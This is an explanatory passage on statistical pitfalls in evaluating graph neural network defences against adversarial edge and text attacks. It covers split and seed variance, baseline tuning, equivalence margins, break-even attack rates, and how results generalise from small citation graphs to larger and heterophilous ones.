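Results vary by chance with the choice of test nodes, how researchers split the nodes into training, validation and test sets, the random numbers used in training (set by a seed), and random choices within the attack. A plus-or-minus figure covers only the variation from whatever the researchers changed between runs. If they trained ten times on one split with different seeds, it includes variation from the seeds but not from the split or the sampling of test nodes.

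Comparing GNNs on a single data split can be badly misleading. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) showed this by testing four undefended GNNs, including MoNet and GraphSAGE, on the public splits and on one other random split of the same size.

| Accuracy (%) | Cora, public split | Cora, other split | PubMed, public split | PubMed, other split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
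| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| GraphSAGE (max pooling) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

When the public split was replaced with another, the GCN rose from third place to first on Cora and fell from first to joint last on PubMed. Its PubMed accuracy dropped by 9.5 points, although its spread between seeds on the public split was only ±0.5. Across 100 random splits, Shchur and colleagues found that the GCN's standard deviation was 1.3 points on Cora, 1.9 on CiteSeer and 2.9 on PubMed.

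All four models did worse on the other PubMed split, by 6.3 to 9.5 points, so the harder split caused much of the drop. Subtracting one model's accuracy from another's on each split and then averaging the differences removes the part of the drop that the models share.

Later work supports the finding that splits matter more than seeds. In tests on five graphs, *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.50 points from changing the seed on a fixed split, and 0.56 to 1.00 from changing the split. *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* (Jami, Altstidl and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the effect of splits to the test set, because some splits happen to put more nodes with same-class neighbours there. This accounted for 2% to 29% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the graph and model.

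Testing many seeds on one split can produce a statistically significant difference that another laboratory's results contradict. In *GraphNetz*, da Costa and Modenesi (2026) trained models with ten seeds on the public Cora split and found GCN 1.8 points better than GAT, a difference that stayed significant after they corrected for testing several pairs. On the same split, Shchur and colleagues had found GAT 0.9 points better. The two groups trained the models differently, and more seeds would not have shown how much that mattered. Across ten varied tasks, da Costa and Modenesi found no significant differences among four standard GNNs.

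Some results hold when the data split changes. *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data* (2019) compared its proposed method with others on attacked graphs, first with the standard splits and then with random ones. Every method lost a little accuracy on the random splits, but the proposed one kept its lead, especially when the attack had added many false edges.

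### Standard deviation and standard error

Some papers report the standard deviation, which measures how much individual runs vary. Others report the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent runs. If results over five splits have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, one paper could print ±1.9 and another ±0.85 for the same results.

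Neither figure is a 95% interval. That interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of an average of five runs, and 4.30 either side of an average of three. Gosch and colleagues reported clean accuracies for CiteSeer from three splits, with standard errors of about three points, so each has an interval of roughly 13 points either side. The interval for the difference between two of their models could be much narrower, but calculating it requires the results for each split. Random splits of one small graph also share many nodes, so they aren't fully independent and the usual formula probably understates the error.

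For a fixed amount of computing, adding splits reduces the standard error of mean accuracy more than adding seeds. If accuracy has a standard deviation of two points between splits and one point between seeds, a hundred seeds on one split give a standard error of 2.0 points, because the split never changes. Ten splits with one seed each give a standard error of only 0.7 points.

Wang and colleagues, who defend a graph by adding artificial nodes, show how much it can help to compare defences in matched runs. On the clean Cora graph, the existing defence SG-GSR scored 85.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over ten runs. Adding artificial nodes raised the score by 0.4 points, which is small relative to that spread. When they ran the two versions in matched pairs, however, the gain had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so it was consistent between runs. The matched runs don't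 account for the sampling of test nodes, though, and on a test set of 1,000 a gain of 0.4 points is four nodes.

### Chance in the attack

Attacks also add variation to the results. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked a trained ProGNN and then retrained it on the perturbed graph, the attack worked only if the retraining used the same seed. They solved this by computing the attack against several models trained with different seeds. A test with a single seed could have made ProGNN look either robust or vulnerable, depending on the seed.

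Averaging over repeated attacks is right for estimating the damage from a typical attempt, but the lowest accuracy is a better estimate of the worst case, since an attacker who can try several times will use the most harmful graph.

In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack flipped 6.8% of GNNGuard's correct predictions on Cora, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over 15 runs. It flipped 29.6% of the GCN's, with a printed deviation of 0.05. That must be a fraction, meaning five points, because with 50 targets in each run the rate can change only in steps of two points. Both standard errors are then a little over one point, so the 23-point gap between the models is far too large to be chance. The order of the attacks is much less certain, because three of them flipped 29.6%, 29.3% and 28.5% of the GCN's correct predictions, and those differences are well within the error.

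### Selecting the best result

Each of Wang's pruning figures is the best test accuracy over 200 epochs (passes through the training data), and Wang leaves a selection rule based on validation nodes to future work. The highest of several noisy measurements is too high on average. If ten effectively independent checkpoints varied by half a point, the best would be about 0.8 points above the average. Wang selected results the same way for the original and pruned graphs, so part of this error cancels in the difference between them. But the model whose accuracy fluctuates more gets the larger boost, and pruning's only lead under attack was 0.1 points.

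Choosing a defence's settings by its accuracy on the attacked test nodes also inflates the reported accuracy. The best of ten filter thresholds scores well partly by chance, and it may also suit the particular edges that the attack adds. Choosing the threshold on validation nodes removes the first problem, and tuning with one attack and testing with another can reduce the second.

Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the defences and the GCN on the adaptive attacks from their own evaluation. They held clean accuracy constant, which matters because a defence could otherwise seem to improve simply by using the edges less. Tuning on the test attacks should have made the defences look better than they are, so their negative conclusion is stronger because most defences still failed to beat the GCN by a meaningful amount.

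Tuning a defence separately for each attack is sometimes fair. Wang and colleagues chose the number of artificial nodes by validation accuracy at every attack budget. For a GCN on Cora, they added twice as many artificial nodes as labelled ones when the graph was clean, and five times as many when Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. Under poisoning, a defender could do the same without knowing about the attack, because the perturbed graph and the validation labels are available before training. However, the clean and attacked accuracies then come from different settings, so they describe the tuning procedure rather than a single setting. Tuning for each attack would be unfair in an evasion test, since the defender has to fix the model before the attack.

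Testing many combinations of graph, attack and budget also produces some significant results by chance. If a defence had no effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Da Costa and Modenesi use the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

### Tuning the undefended model

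Tuning can change a GCN's clean accuracy by more than many defences do. In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) compared accuracies from earlier papers with those of GCNs they tuned themselves.

| GCN accuracy (%) | Earlier papers | Tuned | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6 | 85.1 | 3.5 |
| CiteSeer | 71.6 | 73.1 | 1.5 |
| PubMed | 78.8 | 81.1 | 2.3 |

Suppose a defence scores 82% on Cora. It appears to improve clean accuracy slightly over a baseline of 81.6%, but it is three points below the tuned GCN. The defence might improve with tuning too, so a fair comparison requires a similar hyperparameter search for both models.

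The tuned models differ somewhat from the original GCN because Luo and colleagues' search also covered networks of up to ten layers, normalisation, and shortcuts that carry a node's own features past a layer. Changing only the search method seems to matter much less. *Diffusing to the Top* (2024) tuned a GCN on Cora with five search methods, and all the results were between 81.5% and 82.3%.

How much tuning helps also depends on the data. According to *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024), tuning raised a GCN's accuracy by an average of 23 points on graphs with low homophily and many labels, and by less than one point in the other three settings tested. Much of that 23-point average comes from two tiny graphs, Cornell and Wisconsin, which gained 49 points, compared with nine for the other low-homophily graphs.

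Tuning also affects the result under attack. Ngo and colleagues compared models selected by validation accuracy with models that used fixed settings. In one comparison, they used SGA, an attack that searches only a small part of the graph around its target, to poison GIN, a GNN that adds up the neighbours' features. Selection shifted the attack's success rate by about 15 points on average. The selected models were generally easier to attack on Cora and CiteSeer, but sometimes harder on PubMed. An untuned baseline can therefore hide a loss of clean accuracy and, on some graphs, make the defence's gain under attack look smaller than it is, but the direction of the error isn't known until someone tunes the baseline.

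### Showing that a clean loss is small

A finding of "no significant loss of clean accuracy" does not show that the loss is zero or even small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about claims that compression leaves a model nearly unchanged: "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable".

Suppose a defence is tested on 1,000 nodes, where it makes 51 correct predictions wrong and corrects 49 others. Measured accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, and the difference is not significant under McNemar's test. But the 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 1.8, and a loss of 1.8 points could make the defence not worth using. With the same proportions on 10,000 nodes, the interval would run from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 0.7.

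In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin $\delta$, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then assume that the true difference is at least $\delta$, rather than zero, and check whether the data rule this out. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) shows that both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. In the example, a test with a one-point margin would fail with 1,000 nodes and pass with 10,000.

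Nobody objects if a defence raises clean accuracy, so for this purpose only one of the two tests is necessary. If $\hat L$ is the measured loss, the requirement is

$$\hat L + 1.645 \times \text{SE} < \delta$$

This standard is hard to meet on small graphs. If two models differ on 10% of nodes and the measured loss is zero, a margin of one point requires about 2,700 test nodes. Cora has 2,708 nodes, including those needed for training.

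The break-even formula offers a way to choose the margin. If attacks occur with probability $p$ and the defence gains $G$ points under attack, it is worth using as long as the clean loss is below

$$\delta = \frac{p\,G}{1-p}$$

Soft-Median-GDC gained 13 points of accuracy under attack on Cora at the 25% budget. For a gain of that size, an operator who expected attacks 5% of the time could accept a loss of up to 0.7 points in clean accuracy, while one who expected attacks half the time could accept up to 13 points.

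Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could always pick one that the data satisfy. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two classifiers of medical images, fixed its margin in advance and also reports the smallest margin at which the models would have passed, so readers can apply their own. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derived its margins from the data afterwards, so it presents them only as bounds on how large an effect could be and doesn't claim equivalence.

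Stating a margin doesn't by itself make a test an equivalence test. Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026), in *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, decided before four follow-up experiments that they would revise their conclusion only if pretrained GNNs led a simpler method by at least one point, with a 95% interval above zero. They point out that failing to meet this rule doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Their intervals also cover only variation across training seeds on one fixed split of each graph. A claim that a defence lowers clean accuracy on Cora by less than 0.7 points, whichever nodes are labelled, would need an interval that also covers variation across splits.

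## Does a balance found on a few datasets hold on other graphs?

Most claims about the balance between clean and attacked accuracy are based on two or three small citation networks. Whether they hold on other graphs depends on those graphs and on what a paper means by a good or optimal balance.

### What "optimal" would have to mean

Many defences have a setting that controls how strongly they act, such as the similarity threshold below which a filter deletes an edge. Each value of the setting gives a clean accuracy and an accuracy under attack. This pair is called an operating point, and the points for all values form a curve. The table shows four invented points for one filter.

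| Setting | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Best choice at attack rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 82.0 | 50.0 | below 4.8% |
| Mild | 81.5 | 60.0 | from 4.8% to 20% |
| Medium | 80.0 | 66.0 | from 20% to 57% |
| Strict | 76.0 | 69.0 | above 57% |

The last column comes from applying the break-even formula to each setting and the next stricter one. Every setting, including no filter, is the best choice at some attack rate, so "optimal" has no meaning without a stated weight for each accuracy.

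If the setting $s$ can vary smoothly, the best value maximises the expected accuracy $(1-p)\,C(s) + p\,A(s)$, where $p$ is the attack rate, $C$ the clean accuracy and $A$ the attacked accuracy. At that value,

$$\frac{dA}{dC} = -\frac{1-p}{p}$$

When attacks occur 10% of the time, the right-hand side is −9. The operator should make the filter stricter only while each point of clean accuracy lost adds more than nine points of accuracy under attack.

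The curve also depends on the attack. If an adaptive attack lowered the four attacked accuracies to 48%, 51%, 52% and 52%, the mild setting would be best at attack rates from 14% to 60%. The strict setting would never be best, because its clean accuracy is four points lower than the medium setting's and it is no more accurate under attack. For someone who expects attacks 30% of the time, the medium setting is best against the first attack and the mild setting is best against the second. A larger attack budget would also change the curve.

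A table with one row per method gives only one point on each method's trade-off curve, so it can't show that any method is at its best setting.

Published curves usually don't show how clean accuracy and robustness trade off as a defence's settings change. Mujkanovic and colleagues, for example, plot accuracy against the attacker's budget, with each defence at one fixed setting. Their results still give some evidence of how well designers choose settings. Wherever their retuning made a defence more robust at the same clean accuracy, the published setting wasn't optimal against their adaptive attacks at any attack rate above zero.

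### What the standard graphs have in common

The usual test graphs are Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The next table compares them with two less typical graphs, using statistics from Lee and Park. The average number of neighbours is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average neighbours | Classes | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 3.9 | 7 | 0.80 |
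| CiteSeer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3.5 | 6 | 0.73 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.80 |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 1,157,799 | 13.7 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Chameleon, without duplicates | 890 | 8,854 | 19.9 | 5 | 0.23 |

The three standard graphs are all citation networks with few classes, few neighbours per node, strong homophily and features taken from the papers' text. A result that holds on all three has therefore been tested only on graphs that are much alike.

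Researchers have criticised the narrow choice of datasets since at least 2021, when Zheng and colleagues complained that most attacks and defences had been tested only on very small graphs, for example with fewer than 10,000 nodes. In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues noted that most defences had been developed using only Cora-ML and CiteSeer, and asked whether robustness might be even worse on other graphs. In 2026, Ngo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other area of machine learning where most results rely on so few datasets.

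A dataset's name does not reliably identify which version of a graph was used. Ngo and colleagues list CiteSeer with 3,327 nodes and 3,668 edges, but the edge count matches the 2,110-node version in the table above, so their entry probably mixes two versions.

These shared traits favour defences that delete edges between dissimilar nodes. On a homophilous graph with text features, many such edges either come from an attacker or join papers of different classes, so removing them may improve a GCN's accuracy.

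On a heterophilous graph, such a filter can remove most of the useful edges. Suppose it deletes 80% of the edges between classes and 10% of those within a class, and a node has 20 neighbours. The earlier two-class formula gives how much one round of averaging improves the node's features, and a value below 1 means averaging makes them worse.

| | 15 of 20 neighbours in the node's own class | 15 of 20 neighbours in the other class |
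|---|---|---|
| Average number left after filtering | 13.5 own, 1 other | 4.5 own, 3 other |
| Improvement without the filter | 5.8 times | 3.9 times |
| Improvement with the filter | 11.8 times | 0.7 times |

The filter recognises edges between classes equally well in both columns. In the first, it removes noise and doubles the benefit of averaging. In the second, those edges were informative, and the filter leaves a nearly even mix of classes, which is a poor guide to the node's own class. With no attack on either graph, the same setting raises clean accuracy on the first and lowers it on the second.

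Nodes in the standard graphs have few neighbours, so a few adversarial edges do more damage there than in graphs where nodes have many neighbours. This leaves a defence more lost accuracy to recover.

### One purifier on three graphs

Lee and Park tested GPR-GAE, the purifier that learns to restore a graph after random edge changes, on CiteSeer, PubMed and OGB-arXiv. They computed PRBCD attacks on a plain GCN with a budget of 25% of the test nodes' edges, then transferred the perturbed graphs to the GCN behind the purifier.

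| | CiteSeer | PubMed | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean (%) | 71.5 | 75.1 | 70.8 |
| GCN, attacked (%) | 40.0 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| GCN with GPR-GAE, clean (%) | 71.2 | 75.1 | 69.1 |
| GCN with GPR-GAE, attacked (%) | 68.7 | 73.5 | 49.2 |
| Share of the lost accuracy recovered | 91% | 96% | 22% |
| Break-even attack rate | 1% | 0% | 22% |

On the two smaller graphs, CiteSeer and PubMed, the purifier recovers almost all the accuracy lost to the attack and barely lowers clean accuracy. On OGB-arXiv, it recovers about a fifth of the loss and lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points. An operator who expected attacks 10% of the time would want the purifier on the two smaller graphs but not on OGB-arXiv.

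The 1% break-even rate for CiteSeer is imprecise, because a loss of 0.3 points is less than one node in a test set of about 211. If the true loss were two points, the break-even rate would be about 7%, still far below 22%.

The other defences in the same comparison also did worse on the larger graph. One of them, EvenNet, is a GNN that uses only neighbours an even number of steps away.

| Break-even attack rate against a plain GCN | CiteSeer | PubMed | OGB-arXiv |
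|---|---|---|---|
| GPR-GAE with GCN | 1% | 0% | 22% |
| EvenNet | 0% | 0.4% | 56% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0% | 7% | 19% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 14% | 8% | 80% |
| GOOD-AT | 14% | 6% | out of memory |
| SVD-GCN | 20% | 12% | out of memory |

The balance between gain and loss did not carry over from the two small graphs to the large one, OGB-arXiv. All four defences that ran on OGB-arXiv have their highest break-even rate there. But their order under attack is the same on all three graphs, with GPR-GAE first, then EvenNet, Soft-Median-GDC and Jaccard-GCN.

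The balance determines which model an operator should use. At an attack rate of 10%, the model with the highest expected accuracy is EvenNet on CiteSeer, GPR-GAE on PubMed and the undefended GCN on OGB-arXiv. The leads over the second-best model on CiteSeer and OGB-arXiv are under half a point, so the best model on each is uncertain. Still, the GCN on OGB-arXiv is almost a point ahead of GPR-GAE and nearly four points ahead of EvenNet, the two defences that did best on the small graphs.

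SVD-GCN and GOOD-AT ran out of memory because both use a matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes. At four bytes per entry, this matrix takes 1.6 GB on PubMed and 115 GB on OGB-arXiv, more than the 80 GB on Lee and Park's GPU. GPR-GAE avoids the problem by cleaning the graph in batches.

A gradient attack through the purifier can't use batches, so Lee and Park had no adaptive result for GPR-GAE on OGB-arXiv. They suggest this could count as an advantage of the defence, but it is a weak one because an attacker might have more memory or use a search that needs no gradients. An attack designed for the purifier could lower the 49.2% further and raise the break-even rate above 22%.

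It isn't clear why the purifier recovers so little on this graph, because the graph and the setup both differ in several ways from those in the other two experiments. OGB-arXiv has more classes, more neighbours per node and weaker homophily, and each node's features are 128 numerical values. Lee and Park also used a GCN with three layers instead of two, trained the purifier on 1% of the edges at a time, and randomly removed half of the edges during its training instead of a fifth.

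Lee and Park's convergence theorem doesn't explain the difference either. They prove that if each cleaning step brings any two perturbed graphs closer together, repeated steps settle on a single graph. In their measurements, one step shrank the difference between two perturbed graphs to at most 45% of its original size on PubMed and 42% on OGB-arXiv, so the process should settle about equally fast on both. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the process settles on the clean graph.

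GPR-GAE also seems to work beyond citation networks. Under adaptive attacks on CiteSeer, Cora-ML, PubMed and Chameleon, it gave higher accuracy than adversarial training for all four GNNs that Lee and Park tried. Chameleon is strongly heterophilous, so homophily alone doesn't explain the weak result on OGB-arXiv.

The strength of a defence can also differ greatly between graphs. Lee and Park ran Soft-Median-GDC with its designers' default settings, which use a temperature of 0.2 on the small graphs and 5 on OGB-arXiv, so the three results for this defence don't all come from the same setting. A neighbour far enough from the median for its weight to fall to 37% at the lower temperature keeps 96% at the higher one, given the same scaled distance. On OGB-arXiv the defence is therefore close to an ordinary weighted average, which may be why it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points and raised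 accuracy under attack by only 1.3.

### Rankings change with the kind of graph

Defences can rank differently even on two similar graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that, under adaptive attacks, GRAND was a good choice on CiteSeer but not as strong on Cora-ML, although both are small, homophilous citation networks. A designer who tested on only one of them could have reached either conclusion, depending on which one they used.

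The differences are larger between homophilous and heterophilous graphs. In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues name GNNGuard as the best defence on homophilous graphs and RUNG as the best on heterophilous ones. The table gives the share of correct predictions that an attacker flipped by changing one edge per target, averaged over the attacks.

| Predictions flipped (%) | Cora | CiteSeer | Squirrel | Chameleon |
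|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard, evasion | 7.4 | 3.9 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| RUNG, evasion | 18.6 | 18.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| GRAND, evasion | 16.3 | 20.5 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| GNNGuard, poisoning | 8.2 | 4.5 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| RUNG, poisoning | 18.8 | 19.0 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| GRAND, poisoning | 20.8 | 23.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |

GNNGuard is far ahead on the two citation networks, but on Squirrel it is only modestly better than an undefended GCN, which averaged 39% under evasion. Its zeros on Chameleon mean little, since it deleted every edge there. The two GNNGuard figures for Squirrel match to the second decimal place, as do their standard deviations. That would be surprising for models retrained on attacked graphs, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

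RUNG does best on the heterophilous graphs only under evasion. Under poisoning, GRAND has lower rates on both graphs, if GNNGuard's zeros on Chameleon are excluded. So the best defence depends on when the attack happens as well as on the graph.

RUNG's low rates may not be a success. Ngo and colleagues explain that it down-weights or removes edges between nodes with very different features. On a heterophilous graph, that could affect a large share of the genuine edges, as it did with GNNGuard. As with GRAND, Ngo and colleagues describe the low rates as a success in the main text and as a failure in an appendix, and they report no clean accuracy that would settle the question.

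The original versions of Chameleon and Squirrel, two heterophilous graphs, contain duplicate nodes. If a test node has a copy among the training nodes, a model can classify it correctly by matching it to the copy, without having learned anything that would help with new nodes. Platonov, Kuznedelev and colleagues criticised the use of these versions in *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily* (2023) and removed the duplicates from Chameleon. Lee and Park used this cleaned version.

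Ngo and colleagues don't say which version of Chameleon they used, but theirs has 2,277 nodes and the version without duplicates has 890. They almost certainly kept the duplicates, which would make up about three fifths of the graph. Their Squirrel has 5,201 nodes and probably contains duplicates too. They attacked only nodes that a model had classified correctly, and the model may have classified some of those correctly because of a duplicate. This could push the measured rates up or down, so the ranking of defences on these two graphs needs retesting on the cleaned versions. Ma and colleagues measured a 20-point advantage for a GCN over an MLP on Chameleon in 2021, before the cleaned version existed, and that figure may be too large.

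### Benchmarks with more graphs

*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares defences on ten graphs whose nodes have full texts. Four are academic networks, three come from e-commerce, two from social networks and one from Wikipedia. The study covers ordinary GNNs, defended GNNs and models that use a large language model to classify nodes. The GNNs' features came from RoBERTa, a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers.

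Lei and colleagues tested evasion attacks that changed 20% of the edges. They computed the changes on a GCN that used simple word counts and transferred them to the other models. GNNGuard was among the best defences in this test, which they attribute to the better text features. GNNGuard's similarity rule works better when nodes with similar features have similar content, and earlier tests had used word counts. A defence's balance between robustness and clean accuracy therefore depends on how researchers encode the nodes, even on the same graph.

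The attacker in that test knew nothing about GNNGuard or the RoBERTa features, so the result doesn't conflict with GNNGuard's small advantage under adaptive attacks. Lei and colleagues report their adaptive tests in an appendix.

Lei and colleagues then attacked the text data by replacing the texts of 40% of the test nodes with different ones written by a language model. The ranking changed a lot. GNNGuard and RUNG were now among the more vulnerable models, while a plain GCN and GAT held up well. They call this a trade-off between resisting attacks on text and resisting attacks on structure.

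The reason may be that GNNGuard removes edges between nodes whose texts differ. In a plain average over a node and four neighbours, the node's false text has a weight of one fifth, and the neighbours' genuine texts can outweigh it. GNNGuard removes the genuine edges because the false text has little in common with the neighbours' texts. If it removes all four, the prediction depends entirely on the false text. Other defences that use features to judge edges can fail in the same way when the features are false.

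Models based on language models had a similar weakness. One of them, fine-tuned on the texts of a node and its neighbours, resisted evasion attacks on the edges better than most defended GNNs. When Lei and colleagues replaced the texts of 80% of the training nodes, this model's accuracy on CiteSeer fell by 25%, while most GNNs lost 5% to 10%.

The effect of an attack also depended on the graph. On PubMed, where the text alone predicts the class well, models relied less on the edges and lost less accuracy when an attacker changed them. On two graphs of products sold online, the edges mattered more and attacks on them did more harm. Before choosing a defence, an operator could compare an MLP with a GCN on the clean graph to see how much the edges matter.

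These results are limited evidence about clean and attacked accuracy. The main comparison averages ranks over the graphs, so coming first by ten points counts the same as coming first by a tenth of a point. Lei and colleagues also included only models with similar clean accuracy, which makes the ranking under attack fairer but excludes defences that gain robustness by giving up a lot of clean accuracy. They had good reason to use strong attacks, because they found that the ranking under weak ones mostly followed clean accuracy.

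They also propose their own model, SFT-auto, in which a language model first looks for signs of tampering and then predicts the class. They describe its robustness as balanced, meaning that it does well against both text and edge attacks, which is different from a balance between clean and attacked accuracy.

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses even more graphs. Its benchmark, GRL-Safety, tests 12 methods on 25 graphs, including citation networks, molecules and networks of facts. It includes no defences or adversarial attacks, so it doesn't measure how well any defence balances the two accuracies. It does test whether a method's ranking holds across graphs and kinds of damage.

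A balance found on a few datasets often did not hold on other graphs. UniGraph2 and OFA are large pretrained models meant to work across many graphs. When Guo and colleagues added heavy noise to the features, UniGraph2 lost 5.2 points on average, but it lost only 1.4 when they deleted half of the edges at random. OFA lost 12.0 and 5.9 points respectively. These averages cover only four of the 25 graphs, three of them citation networks. In a test of predicting missing links in two networks of facts, a method called BGRL scored best on one (0.231, against 0.075 for OFA) and OFA scored best on the other (0.186, against 0.088).

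When Guo and colleagues deleted half of all edges at random, GAT lost only 1.5 points of accuracy on average over the four graphs. All the GNNs in the study received text features from a language model, which probably made them less dependent on edges than models that use word counts. On such graphs, even a crude filter might delete many genuine edges without reducing clean accuracy much, so a small loss is not evidence that the filter is good at identifying hostile edges.

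Clean accuracy may fall when a model is used on newer data. In GRL-Safety, Guo and colleagues trained models on OGB-arXiv papers from 2010 or earlier and tested them on papers from 2017 or later. Accuracy fell by at least 9.6 points for every method, even though nobody had attacked the graph. Most reported losses in clean accuracy from defences are a few points at most. If a defence changes a model's accuracy on newer papers, that change could matter more to an operator than the loss measured on a fixed test set. GRL-Safety includes no defended models, so it doesn't show whether defences have this effect.

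### What small benchmarks can support

Small shared datasets make defences easier to compare. Zheng and colleagues observed that results were hard to compare because papers used different graphs, splits and limits on the attacker. If everyone tests on Cora with the same split and limits, a new defence can be compared with dozens of older ones without rerunning them all.

Small datasets also keep computing time manageable. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, RUNG took about two minutes to train on Cora and 71 minutes on PubMed, while GNNGuard took two seconds on Cora and four on PubMed. At 71 minutes each, trying all 216 settings of RUNG on a single split of PubMed would take more than ten days. Ngo and colleagues limited each search to 120 hours, so their results for RUNG on homophilous graphs come only from Cora and CiteSeer. Requiring defences to run on large graphs would exclude many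 methods before anyone had learned whether their ideas work.

Small graphs also allow stronger attacks. For attacks on single nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues often did best with a brute-force search that tries every single-edge change at each step. OGB-arXiv has about 14 billion pairs of nodes to try, nearly 4,000 times as many as Cora. Accuracy measured under a weak attack on a large graph may therefore be less reliable than accuracy measured under a strong attack on a small graph.

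Such tests are most useful when they produce negative results. The adaptive attack that broke SVD-GCN on Cora-ML covers only one graph, but it refutes the general claim that the defence is robust. A positive result supports a narrower claim, that the defence works against the tested attacks on sparse, homophilous graphs with informative text. It can also help predict which defences will do better on similar graphs, as the stable ranking in Lee and Park's comparison suggests.

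An operator needs to measure the loss in clean accuracy, the gain under attack and the break-even rate again on each new kind of graph. The loss in clean accuracy is fairly easy to measure, because the operator can run the defence at several settings and check its accuracy on labelled nodes. Measuring the gain requires attacking the operator's own graph, which can be much harder. On OGB-arXiv, Ngo and colleagues could complete only three of their seven attacks, and only against undefended models.
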